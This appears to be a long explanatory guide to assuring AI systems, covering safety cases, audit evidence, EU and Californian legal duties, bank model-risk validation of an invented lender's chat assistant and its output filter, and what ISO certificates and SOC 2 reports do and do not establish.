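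The dissent report is the most interesting part of this procedure, but it works only if employees feel free to write a harsh one. Around the time the guidelines appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter is one side's account and doesn't connect the dismissals to any safety case. An auditor who reads a dissent report should still ask who wrote it, who that person reports to, and what happened to earlier dissenters.

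### Criticisms and replies

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support, so they may never run the test that would prove them wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and recommended that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer that they focus on collecting evidence.

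Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. The people who write it look for hazards from the start of development and keep updating it until the system goes out of use. Recorded doubts and dissent reports also help if someone with no stake in approval writes them. At the lender, that rules out the product manager whose bonus depends on how many conversations the assistant handles.

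#### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 that should have identified this danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, caught the problem.

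Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and clearer. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming safety at the outset. Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and use the term "paper safety" for documents that serve only to rubber-stamp a system.

Length makes paper safety more likely. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer given that much material may check the layout and never reach the reasoning. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases, a broader group that includes safety cases. The models found some real flaws but also invented others and made comments too general to use, so a human reviewer still had to correct them. The auditor of the lender's case should begin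 with the open items, since anyone who had counted them in the Nimrod case would have found the 40%.

#### Whether the method fits general-purpose models

A critic can reasonably doubt that anyone could list every hazard of an AI model. An aircraft engineer works from a specification and can list most of the ways a part might fail, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that the same model behaves differently with different instructions and tools, and that evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to compare its output with.

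Feakins and colleagues think the methods carry over to AI but that developers have copied them badly. Most published AI safety cases focus on release and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also run tests, but they base their case for an aircraft's safety on decisions made throughout its design. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism by starting during training. But Feakins and colleagues argue from engineering practice and don't compare AI systems built with and without safety cases, so the benefit for frontier models remains an inference.

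The problem of fit is much smaller for the lender. Its assistant has one purpose, a written policy that defines correct answers, and a limited set of actions. The lender can list the likely harms reasonably well, though customers will sometimes surprise it.

### The file the auditor should receive

A safety case contains only the reasoning. The auditor also needs the records behind it, because its writers chose which results to cite. A good record has a date that nobody can change later, and the auditor can trace it to a particular person and version of the system. Someone else can repeat the work and get much the same result. A good record is also one that staff made as part of their jobs, before they knew an auditor would want it.

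| Item | What the lender provides | What makes it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Every route to the assistant (website, phone app, a retailer's checkout), with the model release, filter and responsible manager for each | The auditor can compare it with the developer's invoices and with network records, which nobody produced for the audit |
| Design rationale | Why the lender chose a filter and human review, what it rejected, and which harms it left uncovered | The date is before launch, and messages from the time agree with it |
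| Test reports with raw results | The 4,800 conversations, every grader's marks, and all failed or abandoned runs | Another team can regrade the stored conversations and recount; the test plan is older than the results |
| Version and change records | Every change to the model, instructions, documents and filter settings, with the reason and the approver | The software creates entries automatically, staff can't edit them, and each entry leads to a test |
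| Incident log | Harmful replies, complaints, outages and near misses, with the lender's response | Staff make entries within a day, and complaints in other departments' records also appear here |
| Exceptions | Each rule or threshold the system doesn't meet, the reason, the end date and who accepted the risk | A person with authority over the risk signed before the exception began |

Another team that recounts the stored replies should get exactly the lender's figure, but if it reruns the test, its result only needs to fall within the margin the lender set beforehand.

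An auditor should also check the incident log in both directions. Suppose the log contains 90 entries. If the auditor takes 40 of them and finds a real incident behind each one, the entries are probably accurate, but this check can't reveal incidents that nobody logged. To find those, the auditor should take 40 complaints about the assistant from the call centre's records and look for them in the log. If only 28 appear, about 30% of such complaints are missing, and the true number of incidents may be closer to 130.

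The exceptions list is worth checking early because it shows what managers already knew. The lender's list should include the sentence that produces false promises. If the product manager accepted that risk "until further notice", the auditor can report both that the manager benefits from keeping the assistant open and that the exception has no end date. The head of risk should have signed the exception and set a date by which the engineers must block the sentence or switch off the feature.

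#### When a log isn't enough

A company can keep millions of log entries and still be unable to explain a particular decision. Suppose a lender's AI assistant waived a $40 fee on 14 November and the customer later disputes the amount. The log contains the conversation and the waiver, but not which version of the fee policy the assistant was using or who had authorised it to waive fees. Without those records, the lender cannot show whether the waiver was allowed.

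*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often this difference matters for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Solozobov made 64 sets of artificial records and damaged some of them, for example by removing details. He then asked whether each set could establish who acted, with what authority, under which policy and on what basis. A simple check that accepted any set containing an activity log wrongly passed 75% of them, and one that accepted any set containing a ledger wrongly passed 50%. Solozobov's own method never passed inadequate records, but it judged only about 56% of the individual properties correctly. He wrote the cases and decided the right answers himself, so the percentages don't show how often real logs fall short. An auditor can still use his questions by picking ten of the lender's fee waivers at random and trying to answer the questions for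 each one.

### What the law makes companies write down

Legislators have begun to require parts of this file, mostly from companies that build AI. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, keep the documentation up to date and retain it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act requires it to cover the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, human oversight, risk management, changes over the system's life and a plan for monitoring it in use. It must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by those responsible. Lawmakers have postponed these duties. Solozobov gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2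 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

If the lender served EU customers, its assistant would probably not count as high-risk as long as it only answered questions about existing loans. But it could fall under the creditworthiness rule if the lender used it to assess who could afford a new loan. The design rationale should therefore record which decisions the assistant may not make.

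The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties took effect. A developer must document how it trained and tested its model and give the documents to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits.

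#### The Model Report under the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers write a Model Report for each model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public safety or society. The report describes the model, its risks and the safeguards, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations and any reports from outside evaluators. The developer normally gives the report to the European AI Office by the time it releases the model, and updates the report if there is reason to think the justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds.

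This is close to a safety case, because the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover both EU and Californian rules, commits the company to writing such a justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". For the lender, a new model release is one of those conditions. The Code doesn't require a developer to arrange the report as claims, arguments and evidence, so an auditor may have to reconstruct the argument.

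#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. As TensorFeed summarises it, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with the reason for it;
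- publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role;
- send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Their auditors should ask for the full version.

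These documents give limited help to a company that buys AI. OpenAI's framework, for example, concerns severe harms such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a false promise of a payment holiday is far less serious. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, not to the developer's customers. The lender can read the public framework and release report, and if it operates in the EU, it can ask for the technical information that EU law entitles it to. It needs a contract clause to find out exactly which release its assistant uses, get advance notice of changes and see the developer's incident records.

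## Independent validation inside the organisation

The people who wrote the invented lender's safety case want the assistant approved. Somebody who didn't build the assistant, choose the filter or run the tests should therefore check both the argument and the system before anyone outside relies on the case. Banks have the longest experience of this work. They use models to set credit limits, price securities and forecast losses, and an error can cost a great deal before anyone notices. Bankers call controlling the harm from wrong or misused models "model risk management". Misuse matters as much as error, because a model that accurately forecasts losses on car loans may be useless for credit cards.

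### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies expected a bank to list its models, document how it had built them, have independent staff validate them, and review each one at least once a year. They held the board and senior managers responsible for all of this.

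The most influential idea in SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. These people need independence, expertise and influence, since without influence even an accurate report may be ignored. At the lender, this means someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the assistant, who knows how language models fail, and whose objection can stop a launch.

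### The guidance of April 2026

Many people thought SR 11-7 was too prescriptive but unclear in important places, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but changes much of the other guidance.

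The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, describes it as narrower than the old one.

How much checking a model needs depends on its risk. The agencies separate a model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, from its materiality. Materiality combines exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) with purpose (how the bank uses the output). A bank may only identify an immaterial model and watch whether it becomes important, while a highly material one warrants rigorous oversight. Unlike SR 11-7, the new text has no provisions for annual reviews or board duties.

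The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many or complex models. They state that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

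#### The exclusion of generative AI

Under another footnote, the guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are still responsible for controlling these systems, but the footnote leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls are needed.

The invented lender has $4 billion in assets, and its assistant is generative. Either fact puts the assistant outside the guidance. If the lender's output filter is a classifier that calculates the probability that a reply is harmful, it arguably fits the definition of a model and isn't generative. At a large bank, the guidance could then apply to the filter but not to the assistant whose replies it checks. A validator should still examine the two together, since customers see only the combined result.

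In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government to clarify how the old guidance applied to AI and argued that its principles should apply. In ABA Banking Journal (2026), the American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the exclusion, saying it would help responsible innovation, particularly at community banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. The objection is fair, though a bank that already validates its other models well has most of the method it needs.

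The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December.

#### What examiners now ask

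Examiners, the officials who inspect banks, had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

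In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, including those in customer service. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", following President Trump's order. The framework's sixteen components include human oversight, vendor risk, testing and independent challenge. It lets a bank classify a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority people have given it to act, and how closely they supervise it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

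Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But banks that know what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers, so the framework could still influence practice.

### Britain and Canada

The UK and Canada define a model more broadly than the United States, and Charles River Associates calls the international approaches increasingly divergent.

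| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Three federal banking agencies, April 2026 | The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, May 2023 | The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, September 2025 |
| Takes effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Aimed mainly at | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models | Federally regulated banks, insurers and other financial institutions |
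| Output of a "model" | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results of any kind, with AI and machine-learning methods expressly included |
| Reaches language models | No | Yes, on its definition | Yes |

A bank that runs the same assistant in all three countries would have to treat it as a model in London and, from May 2027, in Toronto, but not in New York. The simplest approach would be to validate the assistant once, to the strictest standard, and use the report everywhere. The British statement also expects a firm to satisfy itself that a vendor's model meets the standards it sets for its own, which is hard if the vendor won't let the firm inspect its language model.

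### When the supplier keeps the model closed

The lender can't see the data its model was trained on or the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Banks had the same problem with credit scores they bought from vendors long before language models. In SR 11-7, the agencies told banks to expect test results and a statement of limitations from vendors, and to plan for a vendor ending support for its product.

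The 2026 guidance is shorter. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods, but say the principles still apply. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the product and understand its design, development data and performance. The bank should also monitor the product, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and document, justify and evaluate any changes it makes for its own needs. The agencies don't explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor refuses to describe.

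The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reads this passage as covering banks that are unable to validate a vendor's model at all. The passage says only that information may be missing, and it still calls validation of vendor products important. A validator should therefore test more when information is missing and record what the vendor refused to provide.

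Bargaining power is part of the problem. In May 2026, the American Fintech Council (2026) asked supervisors to allow for the practical limits banks face with dominant suppliers, including AI providers. This is reasonable for documents, since a small lender can't force a large developer to hand over its training data. But the lender can test the assistant on its own customers' questions without the developer's cooperation. The agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

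### The lender's validation, step by step

The lender gives the validation to a member of its model risk team who reports to the head of risk. The validator has the safety case, the test report and a test copy of the assistant. All the results below are invented.

#### Inventory and tier

A bank's model inventory usually has one entry per model. For a bought-in language model, one entry per use works better, because the same model may do harmless work in one department and risky work in another. Each entry should record the model release, the bank's instructions and documents, the filter settings, the data the assistant can reach and the actions it can take. Morrison Foerster, citing the OCC's framework, notes that a bank may also record what a system is not meant to do and when people should review or suspend it.

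The inventory confirms that the release the live assistant has used since 20 November isn't the one in the test report. It also shows that the collections department uses the same developer's model to draft letters. If the model gets payment holidays wrong, the same error may appear in both chats and letters, which is why the agencies advise banks to assess risk in aggregate.

The validator then assigns each use to a tier, which determines how much validation it gets. The letters go into the middle tier because an employee reads each one before posting it. The assistant goes into the top tier because it answers without review in 98% of conversations and can waive fees. It therefore needs a full validation before launch and again after each new release.

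#### Conceptual soundness

In this step, the validator checks whether the design suits the job. For a credit model, that means reading the formula and the reasons for each variable. A language model has no formula that a person could read this way, and the lender couldn't inspect the weights anyway. The agencies accept that methods such as benchmarking against other models may be more practical than examining theory.

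The validator can still examine everything the lender added. To check whether the assistant answers from the lender's repayment policy or from general information about loans, the validator changes the grace period in a test copy of the policy from 10 days to 15 and asks 60 questions about late payments. The assistant answers "15 days" 51 times and "10 days" nine times. The nine wrong answers come from an old leaflet left in the assistant's document store. The validator found this problem without the developer's help, and the lender can fix it in an afternoon.

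The validator also asks the filter's vendor what text the filter takes as input. If it receives only the assistant's reply, it will classify "Yes, that's fine" as harmless even when the customer has asked whether to skip a payment. Finally, to find possible errors, the validator sends 500 customer questions to a second developer's model and reads the answers on which the two models disagree. Agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because both models may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

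#### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares what a model produced with what later happened. If a credit model gave a group of borrowers a 4% chance of default and 9% defaulted, the model underestimated the risk. Some conversations also have a clear outcome, though most don't. For example, a validator could take 300 conversations in which the assistant told a customer that no late fee would apply, then look up each account a month later. If the lender charged nine of these customers a fee, the validator has to read each of the nine cases to find out whether the assistant or the billing system was wrong.

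For harmful advice in general, people have to determine the outcome by grading the replies. The validator starts with the eight conversations on which the lender's two graders disagreed, because missed harm is more likely there than in a few conversations chosen at random.

The validator then checks the filter, which the vendor says catches 95% of harmful replies. The lender's engineers had confirmed that figure in a test where the filter caught 190 of 200 harmful replies. The validator reruns the filter on the same 200 replies and gets 190 again, so the engineers reported their result correctly. But the engineers had obtained those replies by asking the assistant the vendor's example questions, all in English.

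So the validator builds a new test from 5,000 real customer questions in the lender's records. The questions are about payments, fees and payment holidays, in English and Spanish, and come from customers who weren't in arrears. The current assistant answers them in a test environment, where the filter marks bad replies but doesn't block them. Employees who can't see the filter's marks grade every reply.

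| | Harmful replies | Filter flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 150 | 132 | 88% |
| Spanish | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| Total | 200 | 164 | 82% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 76% to 87%, so luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain the gap. The false alarm rate was closer to the vendor's figure, with the filter flagging 53 of the 4,800 harmless replies, or 1.1%, against the promised 1%. The vendor may have been honest about both figures, since it measured its detection rate on replies to different questions.

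The result refutes the claim that the filter catches at least 90% of harmful replies, but the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations give harmful advice may still hold. If the assistant still writes 2,000 harmful replies in a million conversations, a filter that catches 82% of them misses 360. If reviewers also wrongly release a tenth of the 1,640 it catches, a total of 524 reach customers, about half the limit of 1,000. The 2,000 is an estimate from the old release, so the lender needs a new random sample of live conversations to check whether the second claim holds.

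#### Monitoring

Banks monitor models because customers, products and markets change. If a bank uses a supplier's language model, the supplier may also change it, sometimes without notice. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets a bank adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to how fast a system changes and how much its answers vary.

The validator recommends sending the assistant the same 300 questions every week. In the first run, 97% of the answers match the policy. The engineers should compare this percentage between runs, not the wording of the answers, which varies. A fall below 94% would be too large to attribute to chance and would trigger an investigation, even if the release name in the records hadn't changed.

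Such a check detects broad changes but will almost never catch a harm that happens once in several thousand conversations. To find such harms, the lender also needs to review regular random samples of live conversations and search customers' complaints. The validator should keep the 300 questions from the engineers and replace some each month, so that nobody tunes the assistant to them.

#### Limits on use

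The agencies expect validation before a model's first use, but accept that a bank sometimes needs to use a model sooner. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This applies to the lender, whose new release went live before anyone had validated it.

A lender can limit the use of a credit model through a written policy, because employees decide when to run it. But customers decide what to ask a language model, and an instruction to the model such as "do not discuss payment holidays in Spanish" may fail when it is needed. The lender should enforce its limits with ordinary software where it can. For example, its account system can send customers to an employee before a chat opens, and its billing program can block any waiver above $40. The validator then tries to get past each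 limit and records the attempts.

Limits also have to cover new uses. If the marketing department wants the assistant to recommend loans, this validation doesn't support that. The model would be the same, but a wrong answer could leave a customer with a debt they can't afford.

#### The finding as written

A finding should let a reader who missed all the meetings understand what is wrong, who has to fix it and how to check that it has been fixed. It names a person as owner because it is hard to hold a department to a deadline. The validator's entry for the filter could read as follows.

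| Finding 3 | The filter misses more harmful replies than the safety case allows |
|---|---|
| Date and rating | 4 December 2026; high |
| Claim tested | The filter flags at least 90% of harmful replies |
| Result | It flagged 164 of 200 (82%; 95% interval 76% to 87%). Detection was 88% in English and 64% in Spanish. The vendor's figure is 95% |
| System tested | The model release live since 20 November, with the filter settings in use on 30 November |
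| Cause | The earlier test used the vendor's example questions, all in English. The vendor declined to describe its training data, so the reason for the weak Spanish result is unknown |
| Effect | Nearly one in five harmful replies may reach customers without review. Spanish speakers bear more of the risk |
| Limit until closed | From 7 December, Spanish-speaking customers with questions about payments, fees or payment holidays go straight to an employee |
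| Action, owner and date | The head of digital service obtains a better filter or adds a second check by 29 January 2027 |
| Owner's response | Accepts the result but asks for a medium rating, because total harm may still be under 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Validator's reply | The rating stays high until a new live sample confirms that |
| Evidence needed to close | In each language, the filter flags at least 189 of 200 harmful replies that neither the vendor nor the engineers have seen |

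The threshold of 189 is stricter than 90% because the whole confidence interval must lie above 90%. The entry records the disagreement about the rating, so the risk committee can decide whether the owner or the validator has the better argument.

### How validation fails

Suppose the validator reported to the head of digital service instead of the head of risk. The same manager would own the filter, miss a target if the finding stood, and write the validator's annual appraisal. Without being told to, the validator might describe 82% as "broadly in line with the vendor's figure" and take it no further. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies list misaligned incentives between builders and validators among the conflicts a bank should manage, but they also hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on reporting lines. The second point should reassure a small lender with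 only one person who understands language models. It can let that person validate systems they didn't build, have someone elsewhere decide their pay, or hire an outsider.

An auditor can learn more about the validators' independence from their record than from the organisation chart. If they have completed 40 validations and never delayed a launch or restricted a use, either the builders are exceptionally good or the validators aren't challenging them. Drafts of the validation reports help the auditor tell which. If the findings became milder after each meeting with the builders, that suggests the validators lack influence.

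Another common failure is to validate the document instead of the system. The validator checks that the description of the assistant covers every required topic and has the required signatures, then approves it. This is more tempting with a closed model, because the supplier's papers are easy to obtain and the model is hard to inspect. At the lender, a review of this kind would have accepted the 95%, because the test file was complete and its arithmetic was right, and would have missed the old leaflet. An auditor can check whether the validation report contains at least one figure that the validator produced and the builders hadn't already supplied. If it doesn't, the validator probably never tested the system.

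An organisation can also close a finding without solving the problem. In January, the filter's vendor sends an update with a note that it "improves Spanish performance", and the head of digital service attaches the note to a request to close finding 3. The engineers had sent the vendor the 36 harmful replies that the filter missed, and the new version catches 34 of them. The validator then tries 200 new harmful replies in the same mix of languages, and the filter catches 166, or 83%, because the vendor has taught it to recognise little beyond the examples the engineers sent.

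Internal audit is the natural group to catch this. Under the 2026 guidance, it generally judges whether the validators' work is rigorous and effective rather than repeating it. It could take 20 closed findings and ask for the retest behind each one. If eight have only an email from the owner, the auditors should reopen those eight and tell the risk committee how long the lender has treated them as solved.

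## What certificates and assurance reports establish

The invented lender's validator has found that the output filter catches only 82% of harmful replies. When the head of digital service complains, the filter's vendor sends a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and a SOC 2 report with a clean opinion. Both may be genuine despite the validator's finding, because neither examiner had any reason to count the harmful replies the filter missed.

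The table compares the documents an AI supplier is most likely to offer. In it, a CPA is a US-licensed certified public accountant, the AICPA is the American Institute of CPAs, and AIUC is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up.

| Instrument | What it covers | Criteria | Who examines, and how often | What a holder may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing the risks of AI | Recommended outcomes, which each organisation adapts | Nobody has to; there is no certificate | "NIST certified" or "NIST approved" |
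| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The standard's requirements and the controls the organisation selects | A certification body; a full audit every three years, with smaller ones at least yearly | That a model or product is certified, safe or accurate |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Rules on competence, impartiality and audit time | An accreditation body, at regular intervals | That a certifier's clients have safe AI |
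| SOC 2, Type I | The design of a supplier's controls over its customers' data, on one date | The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | A CPA firm, when the supplier orders a report | "SOC 2 certified", or that the controls worked over time |
| SOC 2, Type II | The design of those controls and their operation over a period | The same | A CPA firm, usually every year | "SOC 2 certified", or anything about other systems or dates |
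| ISAE 3000, or the US attestation standards | Any statement that an examiner can measure against suitable criteria | Chosen for each engagement | An independent practitioner, as often as the parties agree | A wider subject or more assurance than the report gives |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC's own standard | An auditor accredited for AIUC-1; a buyer should ask when the agent was last tested | That the agent can't fail, or that the company's other agents passed |

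### Guidance and management systems

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four parts: govern, map (identify the uses and their risks), measure and manage. Betancourt's *AI risk meets cyber governance* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework. A supplier that says it is "aligned with NIST" but can't name an examiner has assessed itself.

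An outside accountant can use the framework as criteria, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. But Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY says in the article that auditors need to supplement such frameworks, because people tolerate less error from AI used in heart surgery than from AI that books a holiday. Someone therefore still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, select controls, justify any it leaves out, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also define how it will verify its systems, but it chooses the tests and the pass mark itself.

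A vendor could hold a clean certificate for years without anyone having tested its filter. Suppose the vendor sells 12 products, and its procedure requires a manager to test every release and sign a form. The certifier picks three products at random, finds a signed form for each and concludes that the vendor follows its procedure. If the filter's form is missing, there is a 75% chance that the certifier won't notice, because the filter isn't among the three. If the certifier does pick the filter, it may find a form that reports 95% detection on the vendor's own English questions. That satisfies the procedure, and the certifier doesn't have to test the filter on any Spanish replies.

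For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, forbids a certificate holder from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. The vendor may say that it has a certified AI management system, but not a certified filter.

In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 introduced additional rules for certifiers of AI management systems. The rules supplement the general ones and are for both certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025). The contents list in ISO's preview (2025) includes conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, the scope of certificates, the use of marks, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. An annex sets out how to calculate audit time, which makes it harder for a certifier to undercut its rivals by spending fewer days on the audit. Aprio is one of the firms now accredited to certify under ISO/IEC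 42001, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

ISO adds that 42006 can form part of AI product certification schemes, which come under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A buyer who wants a certificate for the filter itself should ask for one from such a scheme and check what the scheme tests.

### What accountants attest to

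Accountants in many countries use the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. American accountants use the AICPA's attestation standards. Under either, an accountant can give reasonable or limited assurance. The AICPA has proposed replacing the main sections of its standards on examinations and reviews, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*, so the lender should check which version a future report cites.

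The lender could use such an engagement to get an accountant's opinion on its own claim, for example that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations gave harmful advice in November. The hard part is setting the criteria for evaluating the claim. According to a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, summarised in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable. The report also identifies a lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles to assurance on AI. The lender's definition of harmful advice is measurable because it includes a minimum loss of $25. But the criteria would be incomplete if they left out customers in arrears and readers assumed those customers were included.

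The joint report also warns that evidence can go out of date as an AI system changes. An opinion on all of November would cover two releases of the lender's model, so the accountant would probably want a sample from each.

The company under examination may select the criteria itself. In *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, uses "scope negotiation" for the stage when a supplier works out which risks it is trying to control. Those choices later help determine the criteria. A reader should therefore read the criteria before the opinion.

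#### SOC 2

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports are the most common reports that technology suppliers obtain under the American standards. For every report, a CPA firm examines the supplier's security controls. The supplier decides whether the report also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*. If the filter's vendor adopts a sound rule for approving software changes on 30 June and ignores it from 1 July, a Type I report as of 30 June would be clean, but a Type II report for the following six months should reveal that the vendor ignored the rule.

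In a SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion, which can be unqualified (clean), qualified or adverse, or declines to give one. Suppliers often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant", but both phrases are wrong. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the report isn't a certification, and the same journal's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance". The full report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system to understand it. A supplier can order a SOC 3 report for the general public.

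### Reading the vendor's documents

The lender can learn most of what it needs from six places in the vendor's SOC 2 report and one on its ISO certificate. The entries are invented.

| Where to look | What the lender finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Type II, unqualified | The controls met the criteria overall, though some may have failed at times |
| Scope statement | Security only | The auditor didn't examine processing integrity, the category closest to whether the filter works |
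| System boundary | The customer website and the database of customers' settings; not the filter's model or the company that hosts it | The lender has no evidence about the model and needs a separate report from the host |
| Period covered | 1 January to 30 June 2026 | There is no evidence about the five months since |
| Exceptions | Two of 25 former employees still had access to the customer website after leaving | The lender should ask whether anyone used that access, and what the vendor changed |
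| Controls left to the customer | Customers choose the filter's settings and test it on their own content | The lender has to do the test it hoped the report would replace |
| Accreditation mark, on the ISO certificate | The certifier's logo, but no accreditation body's | The lender should look for the certifier in an accreditation body's register |

The scope, boundary and period matter more than the opinion. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* points out that a SOC 2 opinion covers only the controls in scope and the stated period. To cover the period after June, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed. The vendor's own managers write that letter, so it provides no assurance. Adding processing integrity to the scope would only partly help, because the auditor compares controls with what the vendor has promised its customers. If the vendor's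 contracts don't promise a detection rate, the auditor may have no reason to look at one.

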